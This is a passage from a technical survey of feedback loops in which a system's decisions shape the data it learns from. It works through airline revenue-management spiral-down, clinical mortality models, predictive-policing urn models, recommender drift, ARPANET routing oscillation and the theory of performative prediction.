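These thresholds depend on the assumption that average recorded demand equals the number of seats reserved. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption is strong and that a bell curve is unrealistic because it permits negative demand. They studied the model because revenue managers had used such models many times.

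Kleywegt and colleagues also simulated a mixed group of passengers. A 100-seat flight attracts, on average, 50 people who will only pay the discount fare of 0.7, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who will only buy the high fare of 1. The airline wrongly believes that 75 discount passengers arrive, followed by 75 high-fare ones. If it applied Littlewood's rule to that belief and never updated, its protection level, the number of seats reserved for high-fare passengers, would be 70. The best level is 95, but a level of 70 would lose only about 6% of revenue, calculated from the average arrivals. When the simulated airline started at 100 and updated the level from actual high-fare sales, the level fell towards zero over some 2,000 flights. Revenue at zero is more than a quarter below the best, so in this case the airline would have done better to keep its wrong forecast.

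### Why more data does not help

With each extra flight, the airline can estimate more precisely how many high-fare tickets it sells at the current protection level. But the forecast requires knowing how that number would change at another level, which the airline's model can't represent because it treats demand as independent of what the airline offers. After a thousand flights with no seats reserved for high fares, the airline would therefore be almost certain that high-fare demand is zero.

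While the protection level is falling, the airline's own records contain the evidence it needs to correct its error, but its model cannot use that evidence. In the 80-customer example, total sales stay at 80, and high-fare sales are always 20 below the number of reserved seats until they reach zero. An analyst who plotted sales against reserved seats would see that each seat released at a discount reduces high-fare sales by one. Once the protection level stays at zero, new records lack the variation needed to show this.

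Missing records of the customers an airline turned away can worsen the downward spiral, but they do not cause it. Airlines often try to estimate how many customers they turned away after a flight sold out, a correction known as unconstraining. In Eijken's deterministic case, the airline observes every customer and its forecasts still spiral down. In stock control, missing records do cause a similar loop. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulates a warehouse that forecasts demand from sales and ignores the customers it lost when stock ran out. After each stockout it orders too little, which makes the next stockout more likely. The paper acknowledges that a real inventory manager would correct such forecasts by hand, and an airline's revenue managers might do the same.

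### Models of customer choice and experiments with availability

The simplest repair adds one number to Littlewood's rule, the share u of discount buyers who would pay the high fare if the discount were closed. Belobaba and Weatherford proposed this in 1996. With two fares, the airline reserves seats up to the point where

$$P(D > \ell) = \frac{f_2 - u f_1}{f_1(1-u)}$$

With fares of 1 and 0.7 and u = 0, the right-hand side is 0.7, as in the original rule. At u = 0.5 it falls to 0.4, so the airline reserves more seats. At u = 0.7 it is zero, and the airline reserves every seat because a discount sale gains no more than the expected revenue from the high-fare sale it might displace.

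Eijken tested this repair on a simulated 100-seat flight with about 25 high-fare customers, 25 discount customers and 50 flexible ones. The best protection level was about 58, but the original rule drove the protection level down under all three forecasting methods tried, which cost about 7% of revenue. The spiral continued with u = 0.5 and was milder with u = 0.6. With u = 0.7, one method held the level roughly steady, but another kept raising it, which would eventually close the discount fare to everyone. The correct u is also unclear, because it is 0.5 as a share of all customers and 0.67 as a share of those willing to buy at a discount. The repair also fixes only half of the problem, since the airline still estimates D from sales that depend on its own decisions.

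A full choice model predicts what each customer will buy from any given set of open fares. Cooper and colleagues suggested such models as a remedy. They remove the assumption that causes the spiral, but the airline must then model customer behaviour correctly. *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026) set fees for delivery time slots using one choice model and simulated customers with another, and every mismatch reduced expected profit. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) compared two learning programs, one with a choice model and one without. When customers behaved as the model assumed, the program with the model earned about $330 more than the other. When their response to price had a different shape, it earned about $180 to $440 less. It also earned less in all three tests that simulated customers with a different family of models.

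Experiments supply information that ordinary sales records lack. According to Belobaba and Weatherford, airlines have sometimes closed a discount class at random and watched what customers did. Suppose a flight sells all 100 seats at a discount fare of 100. The sales records would be the same whether 80 of the passengers would have paid 200 or only 20. Closing the discount fare for one flight would distinguish the two cases. Revenue would rise from 10,000 to 16,000 in the first case and fall to 4,000 in the second, so the airline risks losing 6,000.

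Updating from sales can work when customers behave as the update rule assumes. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, van Ryzin and McGill adjust protection levels directly according to how often certain seat-filling events occur, without forecasting demand. They prove that the levels converge to the best ones under the classical conditions, in which customers do not switch between fares. Kleywegt and colleagues used a method from the same mathematical family, stochastic approximation, in the simulation that fell to the worst level, but customers in that simulation did not behave as the rule assumed.

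### Clinicians who follow an imperfect model

Hospital software can make the same mistake in the opposite direction, raising a forecast of harm. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the clinician believes it and provides palliative care instead of treatment. The patient then dies. This does not show that the patient would have died if treated, but a model retrained on the record learns to predict that similar patients will die even with treatment.

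In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They set each model's alarm threshold so that it initially flagged 20% of survivors. Whenever the model flagged a patient who had survived, the simulation changed the record to a death with a probability equal to the clinician's trust in the model. In a batch of 1,000 patients with 100 true deaths, the simulation would change about 180 of the 900 survivors' records to deaths if clinicians trusted the model fully, for a total of about 280 recorded deaths. With 50% trust, the total would be about 190.

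Under full trust, the false-positive rate on untouched test records rose with each update. Adam and colleagues reset the threshold each time to restore a rate of 0.2, but they used the altered records, in which many false alarms now counted as correct predictions. In one test, the AUC, a common accuracy measure, did not show the problem. It measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the ranking barely changed while the alarm rate rose.

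The update method made a large difference. Adjusting the model once, using only the newest batch, left it most vulnerable, and refitting on just the past year's data was also among the worst methods. Refitting on all the data, including the original clean records, slowed the rise. In another comparison, a model trained on 1996–1997 records and never updated did much worse than one updated on clean labels, but better than one updated on labels that its own predictions had affected. As with the airline, leaving an imperfect model alone could be better than retraining it on such data.

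The model deteriorated more slowly when clinicians trusted it less. Adam and colleagues also tried making trust fall as the model's false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose rising threshold made it look better on the old records used to judge it, so trust rose. Of the repairs they tested, discarding every new patient the model had flagged worked best, though this also removes patients who did die. It improved the AUC even when there was no feedback loop to correct.

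Catching the loop early depends on how much clean data the model started with. The proposed test checks for a suspicious increase in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. For a model trained on 100 patients, the test detected the loop after only 30 new patients, but by then the false-positive rate had risen from 0.2 to 0.456. For a model trained on 1,000 patients, it detected the loop after 20 new patients, when the rate was still 0.192. Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. They set the trust levels in a program rather than observing clinicians, so the results show how the loop works but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

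The airline's spiral-down is a rule-dependent failure because it comes from forecasting demand as if the airline's own decisions didn't affect it. An airline can avoid the spiral-down by modelling that effect correctly, which usually requires some experiments.

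## Predictive policing: patrols that produce the data used to send patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol. Some of those records exist only because an officer was there to see the offence, so a patrol in a neighbourhood can add to the evidence for sending another one. The airline misread demand because its model was wrong, but a police force can end up with a misleading map of crime even if it correctly records everything its officers see, because they see more crime where they spend more time.

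The best-known product was PredPol, which grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California around 2010. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and lists the ones with the highest predicted crime for each shift. The prediction method comes from earthquake research, and Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested it with police in Los Angeles and Kent. The predicted rate for box n at time t is

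$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here μₙ is the box's long-run rate, and the tᵢ are the times of earlier crimes recorded there. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω, like the risk of aftershocks. A recorded crime therefore makes a patrol more likely for a while, and an unrecorded one has no effect.

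*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived. They based the estimate on a national health survey and a simulated population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

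Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. The simulated patrols did not change the records, so there was no feedback, and the algorithm was reproducing a bias already in its data.

To study feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would record 20% more crime in every box the algorithm flagged, and added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The gap in predicted crime between flagged boxes and the rest then grew compared with the first simulation. Oakland's police had turned the software down, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported. The simulation shows how the algorithm responds if patrols find extra crime, but not how much extra crime real patrols find.

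### Two identical areas

Ensign and colleagues modelled the loop as an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn starts with one ball for each. Every day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball for that area. Suppose a visit is equally likely to discover a crime in either area.

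Only discoveries change the urn. The first discovery is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so the second discovery has a two-thirds chance of also being in A.

| Discoveries | Possible splits (A balls : B balls) | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:1, 1:2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3:1, 2:2, 1:3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 | 1/4 |

Each sequence of n discoveries with k in A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the total probability of k discoveries in A is 1/(n + 1), and every split is equally likely. As discoveries accumulate, A's share of the patrols settles at a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

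There is thus a 50% chance that one area permanently gets at least three times as many patrols as the other, and a 20% chance that it gets at least nine times as many, although the areas are identical. The force can't detect the mistake from its records, because if A gets 80% of the patrols, it also produces about 80% of the discoveries, as the force expected.

Starting with more records makes the outcome less random but preserves any imbalance in them. With a balls for A and b for B at the start, A's final share follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose average is a/(a + b). Ensign and colleagues took starting counts of 609 and 379 from the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents. Even if crime were equally common in both, about 62% of patrols in the urn model would still go to the first.

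### Unequal crime rates

Now suppose a visit to A discovers a crime with probability λ_A and a visit to B with probability λ_B. If A's current share of the balls is p, the next ball added is an A ball with probability

$$\frac{p\,\lambda_A}{p\,\lambda_A+(1-p)\,\lambda_B}$$

With equal rates this probability is p, so the share has no tendency to move in either direction. If B has the higher rate, the probability is always below p, and A's share drifts down. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100%, even with rates as close as 10% and 11%. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of them.

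The urn can take a very long time to approach that limit. At these rates, the number of B balls grows roughly as the number of A balls raised to the power 1.1, so the ratio of B to A rises by only about 26% each time A's count grows tenfold. Starting from one ball each, a typical urn would need billions of balls to reach nine to one. For two similar areas, early luck would matter far more over any realistic period than which area eventually dominates.

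A wider gap in crime rates speeds up the runaway. Forgetting old records also speeds it up, because it keeps the number of balls in the urn small. Ensign and colleagues simulated both effects for the two Oakland regions, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the allocation moved towards sending every patrol to the first region, which had 56.7% of the estimated incidents.

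### Counting fewer discoveries from heavily patrolled areas

The correction is to count a discovery only with a probability equal to the other area's share of the patrols. In the urn, the force draws a second ball after each discovery and adds a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. The daily chances of adding a ball are then

$$\Pr(\text{add A})=p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p),\qquad \Pr(\text{add B})=(1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

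Both contain the factor p(1 − p), which cancels in their ratio. A new ball is therefore an A ball with probability λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), whatever the current split. The urn approaches that proportion as new balls come to outnumber the original ones. With rates of 10% and 11%, patrols settle at 47.6% and 52.4%.

For example, suppose both areas have a 10% rate and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. Officers make about 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B. The force keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, or nine from each, so the corrected records show the areas as equal. But it also discards 82 of its 100 records. It could reduce this waste by instead weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol probability.

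Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm by filtering the records it received. Over 300 simulated years, the patrol shares varied wildly from run to run without the filter, but fluctuated noisily around the true proportion with it.

The correction works only if every area has some chance of a patrol. The simulations met this condition by sending the officer to an area chosen at random, with probability proportional to predicted crime. A force that visits only the top-ranked boxes would have to explore by sending some patrols to low-ranked ones. The correction also assumes that the rate at which patrols find crime reflects the true crime rate. If officers search more people per visit in A, the system learns how often they find crime there, not how often it occurs. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail in that case.

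### Crimes that residents report

Critics of the Oakland study objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests and did not predict drug crime. This matters because a burglary victim's call does not depend on a patrol having been nearby. Ensign and colleagues' model can show how much difference it makes. They assume that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate, wherever the officer goes, and they give discovered and reported incidents weights that add up to 100%. For the two Oakland regions, their equations imply these long-run shares for the busier one:

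| Weight on discovered incidents | Share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error, but an equal mix reduces it from a complete takeover to about three percentage points. The vendor's defence is therefore strong against runaway feedback, if the reports are representative and don't depend on patrols.

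Lum disputed that the reports are representative. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the human-rights research group HRDAG, she replied that the Oakland data also included incidents that led to no arrest, and that residents of some areas report more crime than others. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys provided an independent measure of it. Unequal reporting would bias a forecast, but the bias would grow only if patrols changed what residents reported or officers recorded.

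### Evidence from deployed systems

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used arrest data from the Los Angeles trial, which ran in three police divisions from November 2011 to January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, randomly chosen to come from either the algorithm or a police analyst. The inputs were reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

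The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the patrol boxes and days when analysts did, across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside its boxes were about double those inside the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were similar for the algorithm and the analysts in two divisions, and lower for the algorithm in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

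The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not change the ethnic mix of arrests. It does not show that either method was fair, since analysts also work from police information, and Brantingham and colleagues say that their results cannot reveal whether the arrests themselves were biased. The trial also does not test for runaway feedback, because arrests were not an input and the maps alternated from day to day, so neither method had a separate history. If arrests had been an input, the doubling inside the boxes could have driven a feedback loop. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if such systems use arrests or discretionary offences. Two of these three researchers had worked on the 2015 trial report, and several of that report's authors held a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in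 American Policing Part 6*.

A later study, *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), looked more directly at how patrols change the records, using data from an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs. The software kept generating boxes under the old settings without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar boxes with and without patrols. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose.

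The direction of the feedback therefore depends on the offence. When patrols prevent robberies, fewer are recorded in the box and its next prediction falls, a possibility the urn model leaves out. When patrols uncover traffic offences, more are recorded, but the software did not use traffic offences as inputs, so the increase could not have fed back into its predictions. Jabri did find that patrols widened racial disparities in arrests, which can happen without runaway feedback.

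The Markup (2021) analysed PredPol predictions from more than seven million that the news site Gizmodo had found unprotected online. The predictions show where the software directed officers, but testing for a feedback loop also requires estimating what the records would have contained if officers had gone elsewhere.

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, the same year that Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, later absorbed its customers. SoundThinking (2025) claimed that its patrol product, ResourceRouter, more than doubled its customer base in 2024. Yet patrol forecasting is not among the four main product lines listed in the shareholder letter in SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). R Street Institute concludes that stand-alone predictive policing has largely receded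 while forecasting has moved into broader police software. New trials continue, including a pilot that researchers and police in Sarasota, Florida, began in February 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Камеры, алгоритмы и полиция*.

### Recommenders that change what people want

In the urn model, the true crime rates stay fixed, so a better way of counting can recover them. But a recommender system may change the interests it is learning, as in Pagan and colleagues' third simulation. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines when this pushes a user's interest to an extreme. It defines interest as weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching points arbitrarily far from where it started, and strongly degenerate if it moves away without limit and never returns.

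Suppose a click on an item raises the user's interest by a small fixed amount, ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount, and greater interest makes a click more likely. At an interest of 0, the chance of a click is 50%, so interest is as likely to rise as to fall. At 1, the chance is 73%, so interest tends to rise further. Jiang and colleagues prove that interest becomes strongly degenerate if the platform keeps showing the item forever. The result holds more generally when the steps are bounded and, far enough from the middle, the average step points outwards and stays above some minimum size. Weak degeneracy essentially requires only some chance of a rise above a certain level and some chance of a fall below it.

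How quickly a user's interests change depends on the recommender. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Recommending items at random changed interests most slowly. Two standard exploration methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, changed them faster, and both soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items, since they explore only to find what the user will click. A system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the top items changed them faster still. Adding a little random noise to that system's rankings sped up the change further, because it uncovered items whose appeal could grow more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the change.

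Adding new items helps because the platform can then limit how often it shows each one. The number of items must grow at least in proportion to time, or some item will eventually exceed any limit. In simulations, random recommendation and UCB stopped the drift even with slower growth, Thompson sampling needed proportional growth, and the systems with perfect knowledge drifted regardless. Evidence from real users is more limited. When Jiang and colleagues analyzed film ratings from the MovieLens website, the result depended on how they measured interest.

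The patrol runaway is a rule-dependent failure. It happens because the system counts discoveries without allowing for how often officers visited each area. Correcting the count removes the runaway in the same model, but requires discarding records and sending some patrols to low-ranked areas.

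## Network routing and repeated retraining: decisions that swing back and forth

In the previous case, each patrol produced records that favoured sending another. On a busy computer network the feedback works in the opposite direction, because sending traffic down a fast route slows it. A system that reacts too strongly can then swing between alternatives without settling. This happened on the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. From May 1979, its routers measured the delay on each link and sent packets along the path with the lowest total delay. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) explains why this rule failed under heavy traffic and how engineers at the company BBN changed it in July 1987.

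### Links that took turns carrying the traffic

Each router averaged the delay on its outgoing links over ten seconds and broadcast the new average if it had changed enough. The other routers then recalculated their routes. This procedure used the delay in one period to forecast the delay in the next, by which time every router had reacted to the earlier figure.

The forecast is good on a quiet network. A packet's delay includes the time it waits in a queue, the time the router needs to transmit it and the time the signal takes to travel, and only the queueing time depends on traffic. On a busy network, queueing makes up much of the delay, and the routers change the queueing time by reacting to the forecast.

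Khanna and Zinky give the example of two regions joined by two identical links, A and B. Suppose the traffic between the regions would fill 80% of one link, and all of it is on A. In their simple queueing model, delay is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of the link's capacity in use. The reported delay is therefore 5 on A and 1 on B, which is empty, so every router switches to B. In the next period the reported delays are reversed, and all the traffic moves back. If the routers had split the traffic evenly, both links would have had a delay of 1.67.

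Three features of the system made such swings likely. First, link costs could vary widely. On a network of 56-kilobit lines, a busy line could look 20 times worse than a quiet one, and a busy 9.6-kilobit line could look 127 times worse than a quiet 56-kilobit line. Second, the system didn't limit how much a link's cost could change between reports. Third, routers processed updates at high priority, so they all changed their routes at practically the same time.

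Khanna and Zinky used the ARPANET's layout and peak-hour traffic from July 1987 to calculate how an average link would respond. A link that reported four times the cost of other links would lose over 90% of its traffic, and the old formula could produce that cost when the link was 75% full. A link was in balance when its reported cost attracted just enough traffic to produce the same cost again. A heavily loaded link that started close to this balance point would settle there, but a small disturbance could make it swing between overload and idleness.

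The swings wasted capacity, since half of it was idle at any time in the two-link example. They also spread congestion, sent some packets on needlessly long routes and triggered more update messages, which also used capacity.

### The 1987 repair

The engineers kept the route-finding algorithm and changed only the metric reported for each link. The routers still recalculated routes simultaneously, because staggering them would have required extensive changes to how the network forwarded packets.

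The new software converts the measured delay into an estimate of how full the link is, then averages that estimate with the previous average, giving each equal weight. The routing cost of an ordinary 56-kilobit line on land stays constant until the line is half full, then rises to at most three times its minimum. Traffic can therefore move from a full line only to paths that are up to two links longer, if the other lines are similar and lightly loaded. The reported cost can change by only a little more than half the minimum cost in one update. A line that has just come into service starts at its highest cost so that it attracts traffic gradually.

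With these limits, an average link whose normal traffic fills 75% of its capacity reports a cost of 2 instead of 4, and loses less than 30% of that traffic instead of over 90%. The cost can still oscillate, but within bounds. However, routers are no longer guaranteed to choose the path with the lowest delay, even when traffic is light. The limits also work best when traffic consists of many small flows, because the network sends all the packets for one destination over a single path and cannot divide a large flow.

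Khanna and Zinky compared peak hours before and after the change:

| Measure | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Average links crossed per message | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Fewest links possible | 3.97 | 3.24 |
| Seconds between a router's updates | 22.1 | 26.3 |

Delay fell by 47% although traffic rose by 13%. This was not a controlled experiment, and Khanna and Zinky accept that part of the improvement came from the shortest available paths being 18% shorter in August. But messages also took more direct routes, with the ratio of actual to shortest path length falling from 1.24 to 1.14. Packet losses from congestion dropped sharply just after the installation, while traffic continued to grow. Together these results are good evidence that the new metric helped, though they don't show how much of the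 improvement came from it.

### The same swing in a retrained model

A model can overshoot in the same way when developers repeatedly retrain it. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the delay on a road. If it forecast no delay, drivers would crowd onto the road and the delay would be 10 minutes. Each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to reduce the actual delay by 1.2 minutes. The service first forecasts 5 minutes, observes a delay of 4, and retrains. It then forecasts 4 and observes 5.2.

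Hardt describes such retraining with a recursion:

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Here fₜ is the current prediction, β is the feedback strength, and s, which Hardt calls the stable signal, is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. The penalty δ discourages large predictions and is zero in plain retraining. For the road, s is 10 and β is −1.2.

The table compares plain retraining with two alternatives. One adds a penalty of 0.5. The other moves the forecast only halfway from its current value to the newly observed delay.

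| Retraining | Plain | Penalty of 0.5 | Half-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.67 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.53 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 3.04 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 5.488 | 4.23 | 4.55 |
| Limit | none | 3.70 | 4.55 |

The stable point of plain retraining is 10/2.2, or 4.55 minutes, where the forecast equals the actual delay. Each plain retraining multiplies the distance from this point by −1.2, so the forecast lands on the other side and 20% further away. The penalty of 0.5 changes the multiplier to −1.2/1.5, or −0.8, so the swings die out. More generally, Hardt shows that the recursion converges from every starting point exactly when |β| < 1 + δ.

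The penalty also changes where the forecast settles. It settles at 3.70 minutes, when the actual delay is 5.56 minutes, so the service underestimates the delay by a third. Retraining with the same penalty would produce the same forecast, so the error would persist.

Hardt gives a way to recover the original stable point from two successive updates. In the road example, the forecast first changed by −1 and then by 1.2, and the ratio of the two changes is −1.2, the feedback strength. The signal is 4 + 1.2 × 5, or 10, and the stable point is 10/2.2, or about 4.55. The method works even while the forecasts are diverging, but it assumes that the response follows the recursion exactly and stays the same over time. If the road's underlying traffic changes between updates, the ratio no longer gives the feedback strength. Moving the forecast directly to 4.55 also doesn't make plain retraining safe,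 because each later round would magnify any small disturbance by 20%.

Half-steps avoid both problems in this example. They multiply the distance from 4.55 by −0.1 each time, so the forecast settles quickly at the right value. The averaging and the limits on movement in the ARPANET repair worked on a similar principle. Smaller steps do not stop a runaway, however. If β is above 1, the observed outcome is further from the stable point than the prediction is, so moving even part of the way towards the outcome takes the prediction further from the stable point.

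### What survives when the model's influence is strong

A penalty can control strong positive feedback, but it makes the predictions inaccurate. Suppose three videos would hold viewers for 10, 6 and 2 minutes if the platform's predictions had no effect, and each predicted minute adds 2 minutes of actual watch time. Retraining without a penalty would raise the predictions forever. With a penalty of 4, they settle at 3.33, 2 and 0.67 minutes. These predictions are far too low, since people now watch the first video for 16.7 minutes, but they rank the videos correctly.

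This is Hardt's main result, that suitably controlled retraining converges to the direction of the stable signal, even if the signal is weak compared with the model's influence. Retraining preserves the ranking here because the feedback is equally strong for all three videos. If the feedback strength were 3.5 for the second video and 2 for the others, the second video's prediction would settle at 6/(5 − 3.5), or 4, and it would rank first. The stable predictions need not be proportional to the signal under Hardt's formulas when feedback strength differs in this way.

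When only the ranking matters, a platform can instead rescale its predictions together to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the signal's direction for any positive feedback strength, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. If the signal has a weight of 10% and the model's influence 90%, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal shrinks by at least 10% with each retraining. Predictions that start at a right angle to the signal come within about 11 degrees of it after 22 retrainings. The guarantee does not cover negative feedback, which caused the swings on the road.

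Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models retrained on a mixture of human-written text and the previous model's output. The human text acts as the stable signal. If it makes up 10% of each new training set, each round removes 10% of the remaining difference between the model's word probabilities and those of human text, so the difference halves in about seven rounds.

The human share can even shrink over time, as long as the shares sum to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the whole difference, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too quickly and permanently leave half of it.

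Keeping all the old text slows convergence in this model, because each new batch of human text is a smaller part of the growing pool. If human text makes up 10% of each addition, halving the remaining difference eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. With finite samples, a model trained on generated text can also lose rare words and phrases, a failure Hardt does not analyse here.

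### How much influence retraining can tolerate

A real model may have thousands of parameters, and its influence may be more complicated than a single number. Perdomo and colleagues prove that plain retraining converges to a unique stable point if

$$\rho=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{smoothness}}{\text{curvature}}<1$$

Sensitivity is the most the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss. Smoothness is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Curvature is a lower limit on how steeply the loss bends upwards around its minimum. When curvature is high, a small change in the data moves the best-fitting model only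 slightly.

For squared error in the road example, smoothness and curvature cancel out, and ρ is 1.2. A penalty of 0.5 multiplies the curvature by 1.5 without making the best forecast more sensitive to the observed delay, so ρ falls to 0.8.

The proof shows that retraining any two models, each on the data it produces, shrinks the distance between them to at most ρ times what it was. Repeated retraining therefore moves every starting model towards the same stable point. The guaranteed convergence is slower near the threshold. Reducing the distance from the stable point a hundredfold takes at most about 9 retrainings if ρ is 0.5, and at most about 460 if ρ is 0.99.

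Repeated retraining can fail to settle even when the model has only a weak influence on the outcome. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is the outcome multiplied by the model's single parameter, which can range from −1 to 1. Suppose the outcome is only 0.01 times the deployed parameter. If the parameter starts at 0.5, the outcome is 0.005, and the parameter that minimises the loss is −1. Deploying −1 gives an outcome of −0.01, and the best parameter becomes 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Because this loss has no curvature, any change in the outcome's sign moves the best parameter to the opposite end of the range, however small the outcome is.

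When ρ reaches 1, retraining can fail. A cleverer method might still find the stable point, as half-steps did for the road. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that problem, so a method that finds stable points efficiently in general is unlikely to exist.

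Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a point stable to within 0.001 on their scale can already be hard at a ρ of about 1.07, very close to the threshold. The hard cases include models with squared-error loss whose data respond linearly to the parameters. The researchers also prove, without assuming anything about computational complexity, that every algorithm needs exponentially many retrainings in the worst case.

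This is consistent with Hardt's two-update shortcut, because Hardt's models have no limits on their predictions, so finding the stable point amounts to solving linear equations. In the hard cases, each of many parameters must stay within a fixed range, and the algorithm has to work out which of them end up at a limit. Anagnostides and colleagues find that efficient methods still exist for ρ in a narrow range above 1, so the failure of plain retraining at ρ = 1 does not by itself show that the problem is intractable.

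### When the response jumps

Some systems have no single stable model. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by Gabriele Farina and Juan Perdomo, cites data from Wisconsin public schools in which students just below such a cutoff are considerably more likely to graduate than those just above it.

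Retraining can swing back and forth indefinitely when the outcome jumps as the prediction changes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the outcome is 1 when the prediction is at most one half and 0 when it is higher. A model that predicts 0 produces an outcome of 1. The retrained model then predicts 1, which produces an outcome of 0, so the predictions keep alternating between 0 and 1. No prediction matches the outcome it produces. The argument that a self-fulfilling forecast must exist assumes that the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, but here it drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the prediction exceeds one half.

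The best single prediction is one half, which is wrong by one half, while plain retraining is wrong by 1 in every round. In squared error, plain retraining loses 1 per round, and the fixed prediction would have lost 0.25 on the same outcomes. Plain retraining on the latest data therefore has a regret of 0.75 per round that never shrinks, so it is not a no-regret algorithm.

Fitting the model to all past outcomes works better. For squared error, this means predicting their average. After a first prediction of 0, the predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each new outcome counts for less as the history grows, so the corrections become smaller.

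### Stability by mixing models

Farina and Perdomo's theorem in that paper applies to any no-regret algorithm, whatever effect the models have on the data. Suppose the algorithm deploys models θ₁ to θ_T, and model θₜ produces the data point zₜ. Written with losses ℓ instead of rewards, the average regret is

$$\frac{R_T}{T}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta)$$

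The operator can mix the T models by drawing one at random, with equal probability, for each prediction. The first term of the average regret estimates the mixture's average loss, and the second is the loss of the best single model on the same data. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produces. The average regret therefore measures how far the mixture is from stability, apart from sampling noise that averages out over many rounds. With a no-regret algorithm, the mixture approaches stability.

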